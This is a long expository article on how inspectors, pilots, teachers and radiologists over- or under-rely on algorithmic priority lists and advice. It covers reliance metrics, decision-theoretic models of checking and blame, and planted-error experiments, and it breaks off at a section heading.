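# Over-reliance on algorithmic priority lists in field operations: how decision-support interfaces shape expert judgement

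## What a priority list does, and what counts as relying on it too much

A priority list ranks cases by a model's score so that staff who cannot take them all know which to take first. Restaurant and building inspectors use such lists, as do some emergency dispatchers, child-protection workers, police officers and mine-clearance teams. The score, usually called a risk score, is a number or category that expresses how likely a stated outcome is, such as a fire or a breach of the food code. A person then decides what to do with the list. She often knows things about a case that the model does not (her private information), while the model has usually learned from far more cases than she will see in her career. She over-relies on the list if she follows it when it is wrong and she could have known that, and under-relies on it if she rejects it when it is right. Both errors can do harm, and it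 is hard to tell from a service's records which of them its staff are making.

### Many sites, few visits

Atlanta's fire department inspected 2,573 commercial properties a year, working from paper files and permits it already held. Madaio, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Firebird*, matched those properties against business licences and other records and found 19,397 more that might need a visit. Even their shortened list of 6,096 was more than twice the yearly workload. They therefore trained a model on past fires and gave risk scores to about 5,000 properties, which staff could see on a map. At one setting, the model flagged 71% of the buildings that had a fire and missed the other 29%, while also flagging a fifth of the buildings that had none.

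In 2015, Chicago's health department, which has over 15,000 food establishments to inspect, began using a model to help schedule the visits. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) reports that the inspectors never see the model's scores. The Director of Food Protection weighs the scores together with expert knowledge and practical constraints, and draws up the schedule. In a simulation on two months of past inspections, the model's order put 69% of the restaurants with critical violations into the first half of the visits. On average, it reached restaurants with critical violations about seven days earlier than the actual schedule had, but it reached some of them later.

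Britain has the same shortage. Food Safety, a trade magazine, reported a backlog of 95,000 overdue food inspections in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, 871 of them at high-risk businesses. The Food Standards Agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme* record, published in 2024, describes a tool for businesses still awaiting their first inspection. The agency built it as a proof of concept and decided against live use, according to *FSA developing an AI based proof of concept that prioritises businesses*. Local officers would have seen a table, a map or a downloadable file with each business's predicted hygiene rating from 0 to 5 and its probability of compliance. The agency told local authorities never to use the predictions alone, and supplied a user guide but no training.

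The capacity cut-off matters most when comparing such schemes. It is the point on the list below which nobody makes a visit because staff or time has run out. Chicago has no hard cut-off because the department eventually inspects every establishment, so a low score only delays a visit. In Atlanta, where there were thousands more candidates than visits, a low score could mean no visit at all.

### How a list differs from advice on one case

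A hypothetical department has 1,000 sites, 60 of them hazardous, and enough staff for 100 visits. Random visits would find 6 hazardous sites on average. The top 100 sites on the list produced by the department's model include 30 hazardous ones. Visiting those 100 gives a hit rate, meaning the share of visited cases in which inspectors find the problem they are looking for, of 30%, five times the rate for random visits. The list is useful, but it leaves the other 30 hazardous sites, half the total, among the 900 that inspectors don't visit.

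Advice on a single case reaches someone who already has the case in front of her. A radiologist who gets a computer's opinion on a scan, for example, can look at the scan again. A priority list comes earlier and determines which files anyone opens. For most of the 900 sites below the line, no one forms a judgement that the list could distort or that could be compared with it. Whether the list recommends a site also depends on the other sites and on the budget. With money for 120 visits, twenty more sites would be recommended, even though nothing about them had changed.

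Each of the 70 clean sites in the top 100 takes up a visit, so inspectors see every one of these false alarms. Nobody visits the 30 hazards below the line, and they go unrecorded unless a fire or a complaint brings one to light. An inspector who relied on her own experience would conclude that the list raises many false alarms and misses nothing. The department's data have the same gap, known as selective labels, because they include outcomes only for the sites someone chose to visit.

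A list can also influence judgement during the visit. Kannan and colleagues point out that a Chicago inspector who finds a restaurant early in her schedule may guess that the model has ranked it high, and inspect it more strictly. The Food Standards Agency identified a similar risk for officers who see a poor predicted rating before they visit. Stricter inspection in either case would make the prediction look better than it was.

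### When an override pays

An override is a decision by a person that departs from what the score or list recommends. With a fixed number of visits, overrides come in pairs, since every site the inspector adds pushes another one off. Suppose she swaps m listed sites for picks of her own. Then:

change in hazards found = m × (hit rate of her picks − hit rate of the sites dropped)

Suppose she replaces m = 20 of the listed sites with her own picks, and the sites she drops are typical of the list. Then 30% of them are hazardous, so she gives up 6 hazards. If 40% of her own picks are hazardous, she finds 8 and the total rises from 30 to 32. If 15% are hazardous, she finds 3 and the total falls to 27.

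Only 3.3% of the sites below the line are hazardous, so the inspector whose picks from among them hit at 15% chooses four and a half times as well as chance. She clearly has information the model lacks. The department still finds 3 fewer hazards when she uses it, because her picks replace sites for which the model's information was better. The result depends as much on which sites she drops as on which she adds. If she had dropped the twenty lowest-ranked sites above the line instead, and only 10% of those had been hazardous, the same picks would have gained one hazard.

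Both hit rates are hard to measure. Chicago's department sorted its inspectors into six groups, and in the model's training data the groups' hit rates ranged from 2.4% to 40.6%. Some of that spread may come from differences in the restaurants they visited, but Kannan and colleagues cite research from other places in which inspectors differed in how they scored. If one inspector visits her own picks and colleagues visit the listed sites, the formula may be comparing the inspectors rather than their ways of choosing sites. The formula also counts every hazard equally. Chicago's model combined 14 kinds of critical violation into one yes-or-no label, so inadequate hand-washing facilities counted the same as cross-contamination of food. If an inspector overrode the list and found fewer but worse violations, the result would be counted as a loss.

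### Names for the errors

Over-reliance, strictly, is following a wrong recommendation when the expert could have known or found out that it was wrong. An expert who had no way to detect the error is therefore not over-relying. The same condition applies to automation bias, which is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over available contrary evidence. Under-reliance is rejecting a correct recommendation in favour of one's own worse judgement.

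Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, define the bias partly by whether contrary evidence was available to the user. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments may show automation bias, but a pilot with no contrary evidence to hand does not. They call the bias weak when the user never consults the available evidence, and strong when she has seen it and follows the system anyway. They also exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload. This may exclude many errors in field services, where a shortage of staff is the usual reason for having a list.

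Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when an inspector drives to a top-ranked warehouse although its file contains a demolition notice. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm or ranked the case low, as when an inspector doesn't visit a site at rank 640 although a tenant's letter about blocked exits is lying on her desk. A supervisor can count wasted trips, but he can't count omission errors unless he knows about evidence like the tenant's letter.

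Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a model's advice, often after seeing it err, even where it outperforms the alternative. The Food Standards Agency listed both tendencies among the risks of its tool. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a large pilot study in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested employment programmes for jobseekers. This was aversion only if the suggestions were better than what the caseworkers would have done without them.

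### The four-cell table

Most measures of reliance start from a table showing whether each recommendation was right and whether the person followed it. A priority list gives a recommendation for every site, either to visit it or to leave it. In the invented department, the list is right about 900 sites (30 hazards in the top 100 and 870 clean sites below the line) and wrong about 100 (70 clean sites in the top 100 and 30 hazards below the line). The inspector who swaps 20 sites departs from the list 40 times, because each swap drops one site from the top 100 and adds one from below the line.

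| | She follows the list | She overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | Appropriate reliance: 882 sites with picks at 40%, 877 with picks at 15% | Under-reliance: 18 sites with picks at 40%, 23 with picks at 15% |
| Recommendation wrong | Over-reliance, if she could have known: 78 sites with picks at 40%, 83 with picks at 15% | Corrective override: 22 sites with picks at 40%, 17 with picks at 15% |

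The adherence rate is the share of decisions that match the recommendation, whatever the reason for the match, so on its own it is very little help in assessing anyone's judgement. Here it is 96% (960 out of 1,000) for both the inspector who gained 2 hazards and the one who lost 3. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which advice is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final decisions could be right in anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of cases, depending on whether they override the good advice or the bad.

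Overall accuracy is not much better when hazards are rare. The list is right about 90% of the sites, but a department that visited nobody would be "right" about 94% of them. It helps to keep the two rows of the table apart:

adherence to right advice = right recommendations followed ÷ all right recommendations

corrective override rate = wrong recommendations overridden ÷ all wrong recommendations

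The two measures are 98.0% and 22% with picks at 40%, and 97.4% and 17% with picks at 15%. The under-reliance rate is one minus the first measure. Experimenters usually report one minus the second as the over-reliance rate, generally without asking whether the person could have known.

An average across the rows can mislead. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) experiment, written explanations raised the combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The combined score rose because participants agreed more often with advice that happened to be right, which is not evidence that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad.

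### Measures that need a first judgement

A decision can match a recommendation without having been influenced by it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first decision already agrees with the advice, an observer cannot infer reliance. Yet the usual grading counts someone as over-reliant if they start out wrong, receive wrong advice and stay wrong, even though the advice may have changed nothing.

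Experimenters get round the problem by asking for a decision first, then showing the advice and allowing a revision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used such a sequence. It makes further measures possible, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formulas. In words:

switch fraction = decisions switched to agree with the advice ÷ all initial disagreements

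relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches from a wrong first decision to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first decision and right advice

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first decisions kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first decision and wrong advice

Someone who always defers has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never defers has the reverse. Someone who correctly decided whether to defer in every disagreement would score 1 on both.

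Suppose the invented inspector had chosen her own 100 sites before she saw the list, and that her selection would also have found 30 hazards. Sixty sites, with 18 hazards among them, appear on both lists. The other 40 on each list contain 12 hazards, which makes 80 disagreements. She keeps 20 of her own picks (8 hazards) and takes 20 sites from the model's list (6 hazards), which together with the shared sites gives 32 hazards. Her switch fraction is 50%. The list was right in 40 of the disagreements and she followed it in 22 of those, so her RAIR is 55%. She was right in the other 40 and kept her own choice in 22, so her RSR is also 55%. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would have given 50% on both measures and a total of 30 hazards. Her 2 extra hazards are enough for complementarity, which means that expert and model together decide better than either alone.

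Field services rarely have the data for this calculation. Staff usually receive the list before anyone has looked at the sites, so there is no first judgement to record unless the service sets out to collect one. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested lay people or crowd workers, and about half of those 20 acknowledged this as a limitation. It is unclear how far their figures apply to experienced inspectors.

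### Grading by the outcome or by the odds

The measures so far judge a decision by its outcome, which is a problem when the recommendation rests on a probability. Suppose an inspector visits all 100 listed sites, each with a 30% chance of being hazardous, and finds 70 of them clean. By the table's count, she has followed 70 wrong recommendations. It would be odd to call that over-reliance if she knew of no better use for the visits.

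*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) separates outcome-graded reliance, which the four-cell table measures, from strategy-graded reliance. On the second view, it is appropriate to accept a recommendation when the AI can be expected to do better than the person, whatever happens afterwards. The paper's example is a pair of loan applications with identical details and identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under outcome grading it was right to follow the advice in one case and wrong in the other, though no one could have told the two apart. The strategy-graded view seems right for priority lists. It applies the override formula with expected hit rates in place of observed ones, so swapping a site is appropriate when there is good reason to expect more from another. But someone has to estimate those expected rates, and a department that has visited only listed sites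 has little evidence about the rest.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance mathematically. They start from two findings that seem to conflict. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they defer too little. Yet when researchers grade the same decisions case by case, most of the loss can come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they defer too much.

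Their answer is to separate how often a person defers from whether she defers on the right cases. They define the reliance level as the probability that she takes the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from her own:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ her own)

The appropriate level is that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible use of it. A person over-relies if her γ is higher than that and under-relies if it is lower. Let R be the ideal decision-maker's expected result, R₀ the better of the results that person and AI would achieve alone, and B the actual result. Let Rₘ be the best result open to someone who must defer exactly as often as this person does. Then:

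reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

In the invented department, γ is 50%, R₀ is 30 hazards and B is 32. Assume that perfect use of everything the inspector and the model know would find 36, and that the best possible result at her present level of deference is 35. Her reliance loss is then one sixth and her discrimination loss one half. Changing how much she trusts the list could help her find at most 1 more hazard. Choosing better which 20 sites to swap, without changing how often she defers, could help her find 3 more.

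## Theories of why experts defer, and when deference is reasonable

The inspector who didn't visit the site ranked 640th, despite the tenant's letter on her desk, may never have noticed the letter. She may have thought that going through the post for low-ranked buildings would waste her morning. She may have read the letter and decided that the score outweighed it. Or she may have believed the letter but followed the list anyway, because nobody would blame her for doing so. Each explanation corresponds to a theory of why experts defer, and some of them make her choice reasonable.

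### Attention

The attention account comes from industrial control rooms. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted that operators of an automated process plant still have to monitor the machine and take over when it isn't working properly. She argued that people are bad at monitoring. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can copy down figures without taking them in.

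The bottom of a priority list is a similar display. In the hypothetical department, an inspector who reviewed the files below the cutoff would find 29 clean ones for every one with a hazard. Having inspectors tick a box for each file they review would probably work no better than the operator's log.

Bainbridge also objected that firms install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. She called this an impossible task. The operator can't repeat the computer's calculations in time, so he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the firm brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the two differ. This objection is strong when an inspector has only the data the model used, but much weaker when she also has the tenant's letter, because she can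 then see that the model lacks information without redoing its calculation.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of automation that usually works. Researchers had mostly treated the two separately, but the review explains both through attention. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention, as when an inspector uses the list while also planning routes, answering the phone and writing up yesterday's visits. If the account is right, she will miss more contrary evidence the busier she is and the longer the list has performed well, even when that evidence would take only seconds to read.

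Inattention explains only some of what happens in control rooms. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She also described an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

### The cost of checking

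An inspector may also skip a check because it isn't worth making. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss avoided by catching it, and c the cost of the check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, derive a more general version in which the worker also chooses how hard to check. Their L allows for the effort of redoing the task and for the chance that the worker gets it wrong too.

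In the invented department, one in thirty of the sites below the line is hazardous. Suppose that reading a site's file and post takes 20 minutes and reveals half of the hazards, and that the department would give up 40 hours (2,400 minutes) of staff time to find one more hazard, after allowing for the listed site that would be displaced. The expected benefit of reading one file is then 1/30 × 1/2 × 2,400 = 40 minutes, twice the time it takes, so the department should want its inspectors to read them.

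If the model were more accurate, so that only 1% of the low-ranked sites were hazardous, the benefit of reading the file would fall to 12 minutes, less than the 20 minutes it takes. A heavy workload can also make reading not worthwhile, by raising c. If spending 20 minutes on a file causes a missed appointment that takes an hour to put right, a benefit of 40 minutes isn't enough.

The inspector may also have less at stake than her employer. If she bears only a quarter of the loss from a missed hazard, the check is worth 10 minutes of her time but takes 20. She will skip it, although the department would want it done. Huang and colleagues show that workers can rationally check less than the institution would like, without any bias or mistaken belief. In their worked example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. They also find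 that a very small difference in the ability to spot errors can separate a worker who checks the AI's output from one who accepts it unchecked, so two inspectors of nearly equal skill could have quite different habits.

The same reasoning can lead an expert to follow a system that is less accurate than she is. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives the rule for someone who must either accept the AI's answer or work out the case herself. She accepts if

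P(AI right) ≥ P(she is right) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

where λ is the effort of working it out, γ the reward for being right and β the penalty for being wrong. If she would be right 80% of the time, and the effort costs her a tenth of what is at stake, she will follow any system that is right at least 70% of the time. With a system that is right 75% of the time, she gives up five points of accuracy to save the effort. She over-relies whenever the advice turns out wrong, yet her policy makes sense for her. Her employer would have to raise her stake in the result or make checking cheaper, for instance with explanations that make errors quicker to spot.

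All of this depends on p, which the inspector has to estimate. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates the time lost to a wrong estimate. In the example, finding an error takes a reader five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if the system's error rate is above about 0.85%. When the true rate is above 8.5%, a reader who underestimates it tenfold saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall because of the errors she misses. A reader who overestimates it tenfold loses only 7. Lijo's experiment used an AI model as the checker, so it isn't direct evidence about people. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the model checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

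Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.85% would require auditing 352 cases and finding no errors. For the invented department, that is three and a half times its whole visiting capacity, all spent on sites the model ranked low. Without such an audit, its staff have no estimate of p for sites below the line. An inspector can therefore weigh costs and benefits sensibly and still check too little, because she assumes the wrong value of p.

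A priority list can make people check less without making their decisions worse. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a person who interprets advice correctly and seeks more information only when the expected benefit justifies the effort. They prove that advice never lowers the average quality of her decisions when there are only two possibilities, such as hazardous or safe, but that it can when there are three. Their example is a treatment that helps severe cases, slightly helps mild ones and harms a third group. Without advice, the doctor gathers diagnostic information before deciding. If advice seems decisive enough, she may decide without that information, even though it would have improved her decision. An inspector who has to determine both the type and urgency of a hazard could be in the same position.

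### Combining the score with what the expert knows

The inspector who read the letter still had to weigh it against the score. The standard method works with odds. Odds of 1:9 mean one hazardous site for every nine clean ones, or a 10% chance. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it turns up at hazardous sites than at clean ones. If the pieces of evidence are independent (among hazardous sites, and likewise among clean ones, the presence of one makes the other neither more nor less likely), their ratios multiply:

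new odds = old odds × ratio of the first piece × ratio of the second piece

An inspector can count the same evidence twice if she reads the file that the model used to compute its score. Suppose one in ten warehouses of a certain type is hazardous, and the model gives one a score that is four times as common among hazardous warehouses as among safe ones. The odds that it is hazardous rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a chance of about 31%. The inspector then finds old wiring and two past violations in the file. If she treats these as new evidence, also four times as common among hazardous warehouses, she raises the odds to 16:9, or 64%. But the chance is still 31%, because the score already reflects the wiring and violations. The mistake is easy to make because her reading agrees with the score, which feels like confirmation.

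In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) state the rule in a form that avoids counting the same evidence twice. The ratio for the model's prediction has to measure what the prediction adds to what the expert already knows. If it adds nothing, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The radiologists in their experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but they also treated them as independent of their own reading of the X-ray, and so double-counted the evidence the two shared. In the paper's theoretical analysis, an expert who only underweights the AI still decides better with it than without it, whereas one who double-counts can decide worse in some cases.

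Private information justifies an override when it is strong enough to change which site deserves the visit. Suppose another warehouse of the same type has a low score that is only a quarter as common among hazardous sites as among clean ones. The odds that it is hazardous fall to 1:36, or 2.7%. The inspector then receives the tenant's letter, which the model can't access. If, among warehouses with such scores, letters like this are six times as common for hazardous sites as for clean ones, the odds rise to 6:36, or about 14%. The site is still probably clean, but it deserves a visit if the inspector can drop a site from the bottom of the list with a 10% chance of being hazardous, though not if she has to drop a typical listed site at 30%. If the model had already used tenants' complaints as an input, the letter would add little and she would have no good reason to override.

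Double counting can also stop her from overriding the score when she should. Suppose the low score is based on a clean-looking file, and she reads the file and counts it as a second ratio of one quarter. Her odds are now 1:144, and the letter raises her estimate to only 4%. She therefore skips the warehouse, which she would have visited if she had calculated correctly.

On this account, deference is reasonable whenever the expert knows little beyond the data the model uses. An inspector who has only the file should follow the list almost every time, and inspectors who know more about their sites from other sources should follow it less often. If inspectors count the file twice, once directly and once through the score, their estimates should be too extreme when the two agree, and telling them which data the model uses should correct this.

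### Blame

An expert can estimate a probability correctly and still follow a list that conflicts with that estimate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow a computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) presents a formal model of a similar idea, in which the decision-maker suffers an additional personal loss if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. In the model, the prospect of this loss makes her follow the recommendation more often and respond to it too strongly.

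A simple version shows the size of the effect. Let an error cost her E, plus an extra B if she made it by overriding, and let q be her own estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Following then has an expected cost of q × E, and overriding one of (1 − q) × (E + B). She overrides only if

q > (E + B) ÷ (2E + B)

If an expert faces no extra blame for wrongly overriding a recommendation, she overrides when she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If the extra blame is as large as the harm from the error itself, she has to be 67% sure that the recommendation is wrong, and if it is twice as large, 75% sure. When her confidence is between 50% and that threshold, she follows a recommendation she thinks is probably wrong.

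Priority lists probably make the imbalance worse. If the inspector drops a listed warehouse and it burns down, the record shows that she removed it, whereas if the warehouse at rank 640 burns down, it is one of hundreds she left unvisited, as the list recommended.

The reverse holds when she is penalised more for following a wrong recommendation than for overriding a correct one. With an extra penalty F for following a wrong recommendation, the threshold becomes (E + B) ÷ (2E + B + F), which is below 50% whenever F is larger than B. If B is zero and F equals E, she overrides as soon as she thinks the recommendation has more than a one-in-three chance of being wrong. A larger penalty for following seems most likely when she had contrary evidence that an inquiry would find, as with the letter on her desk. It also seems likely where professional rules hold her to her own judgement, or where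 everyone already knows that the score is faulty. A child-protection worker who closes a low-scored case against a teacher's written warning might reasonably fear the consequences of being wrong more than she fears an unnecessary visit.

*The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) cites evidence that people blame someone less if she had justifiable reasons for what she did, and more if her reasons were improper. An inspector who can point to a letter should therefore risk less blame by overriding the list than one who only has a hunch, even if the hunch is good. The same paper cites a finding that people blame AI systems that make bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges. This doesn't show that people would blame a worker less because they also blame the system.

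### Telling the accounts apart

An experimenter could plant a letter like the tenant's in a case file and watch what the inspector does with it. If she never opens it, her attention may have failed or she may have judged the check not worth her time. Giving her more work won't show which, because it both divides her attention and gives her more reason to skip the check. A larger reward for each hazard found should better separate the two explanations. If she thought the check wasn't worth her time, she will start to make it. If her attention failed and Bainbridge is right about the limits of vigilance, the reward will help much less, since the people who failed in the vigilance experiments were already motivated.

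If the inspector does read the letter, the experimenter can ask her how likely a hazard is before she decides. An estimate that is much too low suggests that she combined the evidence badly. If her estimate is high enough to justify a visit but she still follows the list, fear of blame is the more likely explanation. If so, she should override the list more often when nobody can trace the decision to her.

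Staff sometimes depart from a list for reasons unrelated to those above. Liu and colleagues point out that front-line staff who disagree with a tool's goals may ignore it. An inspector who thinks the model counts the wrong violations could accept every probability it gives and still visit other sites.

The adherence rate doesn't show why an inspector follows the list. An inspector who reads every file, seldom finds anything the model lacks, and overrides the list when she does might match it on 96% of sites. So might one who opens hardly any files, one who reads them and counts the same evidence twice because she treats the file as independent of the model's ranking, or one who follows the list against her own estimate because she fears blame. A bonus for each hazard found might get an inspector to read the files if she was skipping them to save time, but it wouldn't stop another from counting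 the same evidence twice.

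## Experiments that plant errors in the advice

To test whether people follow wrong advice, an experimenter can choose cases whose right answers she knows, give participants a recommendation for each one, make some of the recommendations wrong and count who follows them. An inspection department can't learn this from its records because they show outcomes only for the sites it inspected, a problem known as selective labels. The experimenter also controls what evidence participants see, so she knows whether they could have spotted the error. That is the hardest part of the definition of over-reliance to establish in the field.

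The number of participants who follow wrong advice is hard to interpret without a comparison group. If 40% of participants get a case wrong after seeing wrong advice, but 25% of similar people get it wrong with no advice, the advice accounts for only 15 percentage points. Some experimenters instead give the comparison group the same wrong advice but say it came from a human colleague. This measures how much more or less people defer because they think the advice came from a computer, but not how much the advice itself changed their answers.

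### Pilots and the false engine fire

Much of the early work took place in flight simulators. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had crews deal with an engine shutdown using either a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. They also compared crews who worked from the checklist with crews who carried out the steps from memory. Crews can read an electronic checklist instead of the instruments if it shows the state of the aircraft's systems. The researchers concluded that checklists that encourage this make crews less likely to gather information and may lead to dangerous errors. They concluded the same about working from memory, which suggests that part of the problem comes from routine and would exist without a computer.

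In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave pilots of aircraft with electronic displays simulated flights on which they could make both omission and commission errors. One event was a false engine fire. *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that pilots later explained shutting down the engine by citing several indicators they remembered as confirming the fire, none of which the simulator had shown.

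Mosier calls this phantom memory, and it is a problem for anyone who asks experts why they followed a list. An inspector might sincerely recall old wiring that was never in the file, and her supervisor would conclude that she had checked. Commission errors can arise when someone leaves a cross-check unfinished, discounts the contrary evidence, or looks at it without taking it in. The inspector's account may not show which of these happened.

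Students made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students who relied on the instruments alone had a much higher response rate than those with the aid. *Automation* reports a similar comparison, in which people with and without an aid faced identical events and tasks. The aid caused omission errors that people without it didn't make, but it modestly improved performance on the other events.

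Automation bias persisted when people flew in crews instead of alone, despite improved displays and explicit training to verify what the automation was doing. Crews also had phantom memories of the engine fire. Training about automation bias itself reduced omission errors, but only among the students. Mosier also reports that pilots who said they felt more accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling other pilots that they are accountable would change little.

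### The same wrong mark from a colleague or a computer

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 1,339 working schoolteachers across Greece. Each teacher had to mark one exercise in her own subject. A checklist beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct, so she could work out the fair mark by counting. Every teacher also saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. This was too harsh for some of the exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved 8, and too lenient for the rest, which had one correct answer and deserved 2. The experimenters told some teachers in each group that a colleague had given the suggested mark, and the rest that an algorithm had.

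They then measured the distance between each teacher's final mark and the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 untouched would be 3 points out. The averages were as follows:

| | Suggestion said to come from a colleague | Suggestion said to come from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 points out | 1.6 points out |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 points out | 1.8 points out |

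When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm. The paper reports a difference of 22%, based on an estimate of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) that adjusts for the teachers' subjects, counties and personal characteristics. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

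The label's effect is small compared with the error that remained under either label. Teachers who thought they were checking a colleague's mark were still 1.4 points away from a mark they could have worked out by counting ticks. Automation bias can't explain that error, because as far as these teachers knew, no automation was involved. None of the four groups marked the exercise without a suggestion, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the suggested mark and how much from teachers' own habits, such as giving credit for effort.

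Teachers finished further from the fair mark when the suggestion was lenient than when it was harsh, whether they believed a computer or a colleague had given it. Press coverage of the experiment has concentrated on the harsh marks, which could give the impression that teachers were good at correcting the lenient ones. The finding about harsh marks concerns the difference between trusting a computer and trusting a colleague, not which errors teachers corrected least.

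Goulas and colleagues' explanation for the difference is less convincing than the difference itself. They asked teachers to rate the original grader's ability, intentions, fairness, sense of responsibility and understanding. Using a statistical analysis, they attribute about 73% of the effect on harsh marks to perceived ability, reasoning that teachers saw a strict algorithm as more competent than a strict colleague. But in the ratings they report, teachers judged the colleague more able than the algorithm in both scenarios. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Goulas and colleagues treat this part of the analysis as suggestive.

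The ratings do show that people can distrust a system and still follow it. On average, teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade their students' work. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". If a department surveyed its inspectors and found them sceptical of the list, it could not infer that they were checking it.

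If the pattern carried over to inspection, staff would more readily accept too high a risk score for a clean restaurant from a computer than from a colleague, but would show no such preference when the score was too low. This is speculative, because a mark affects one pupil, who might complain, whereas a high risk score leads to an inspection. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, have registered a further experiment on whether explanations and information about context help teachers tell good advice from bad.

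### Radiologists and a real model's errors

Researchers can also use the errors a working model makes on its own. They can't choose which advice is wrong, but the errors occur as often, and in the same kinds of case, as they would in practice. Agarwal and colleagues did this with 180 professional radiologists and 324 past patients. The radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a model's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the model had never been given. For each possible disease, they gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers used the average opinion of five other specialists who had read the same cases as the right answer.

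The model was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, the gap between their estimates and the model's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy didn't improve on average, and they took about 4% longer over each case. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates about 5% closer to the right answer.

The average was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the model's help when its prediction was close to 0% or 100%, and worse when it was in the middle. They also did better when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been almost certain that the disease was absent. For example, a radiologist might rightly give a disease a 5% chance, see that the model gives it 50%, and raise her own estimate to 15%. She has given the model little weight, but her estimate is now less accurate.

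A person can give the model too little weight and also double-count the evidence it shares with their own reading, even on the same case. Telling people to trust the model more would address only the first mistake. In the November 2025 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is better to give each case to either the model or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with the model's help.

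This experiment has its own weakness, because the panel's diagnoses aren't certain. Most of the diseases have no definitive test, so the panel may make some of the same errors as the participants. The results did hold up when Agarwal and colleagues defined the right answer in other ways, including by pooling the participants' own opinions. Experiments that plant errors avoid this problem because no one disputes the right answer, such as a score of 8 out of 10 for four correct answers out of five.

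### Does expertise protect?

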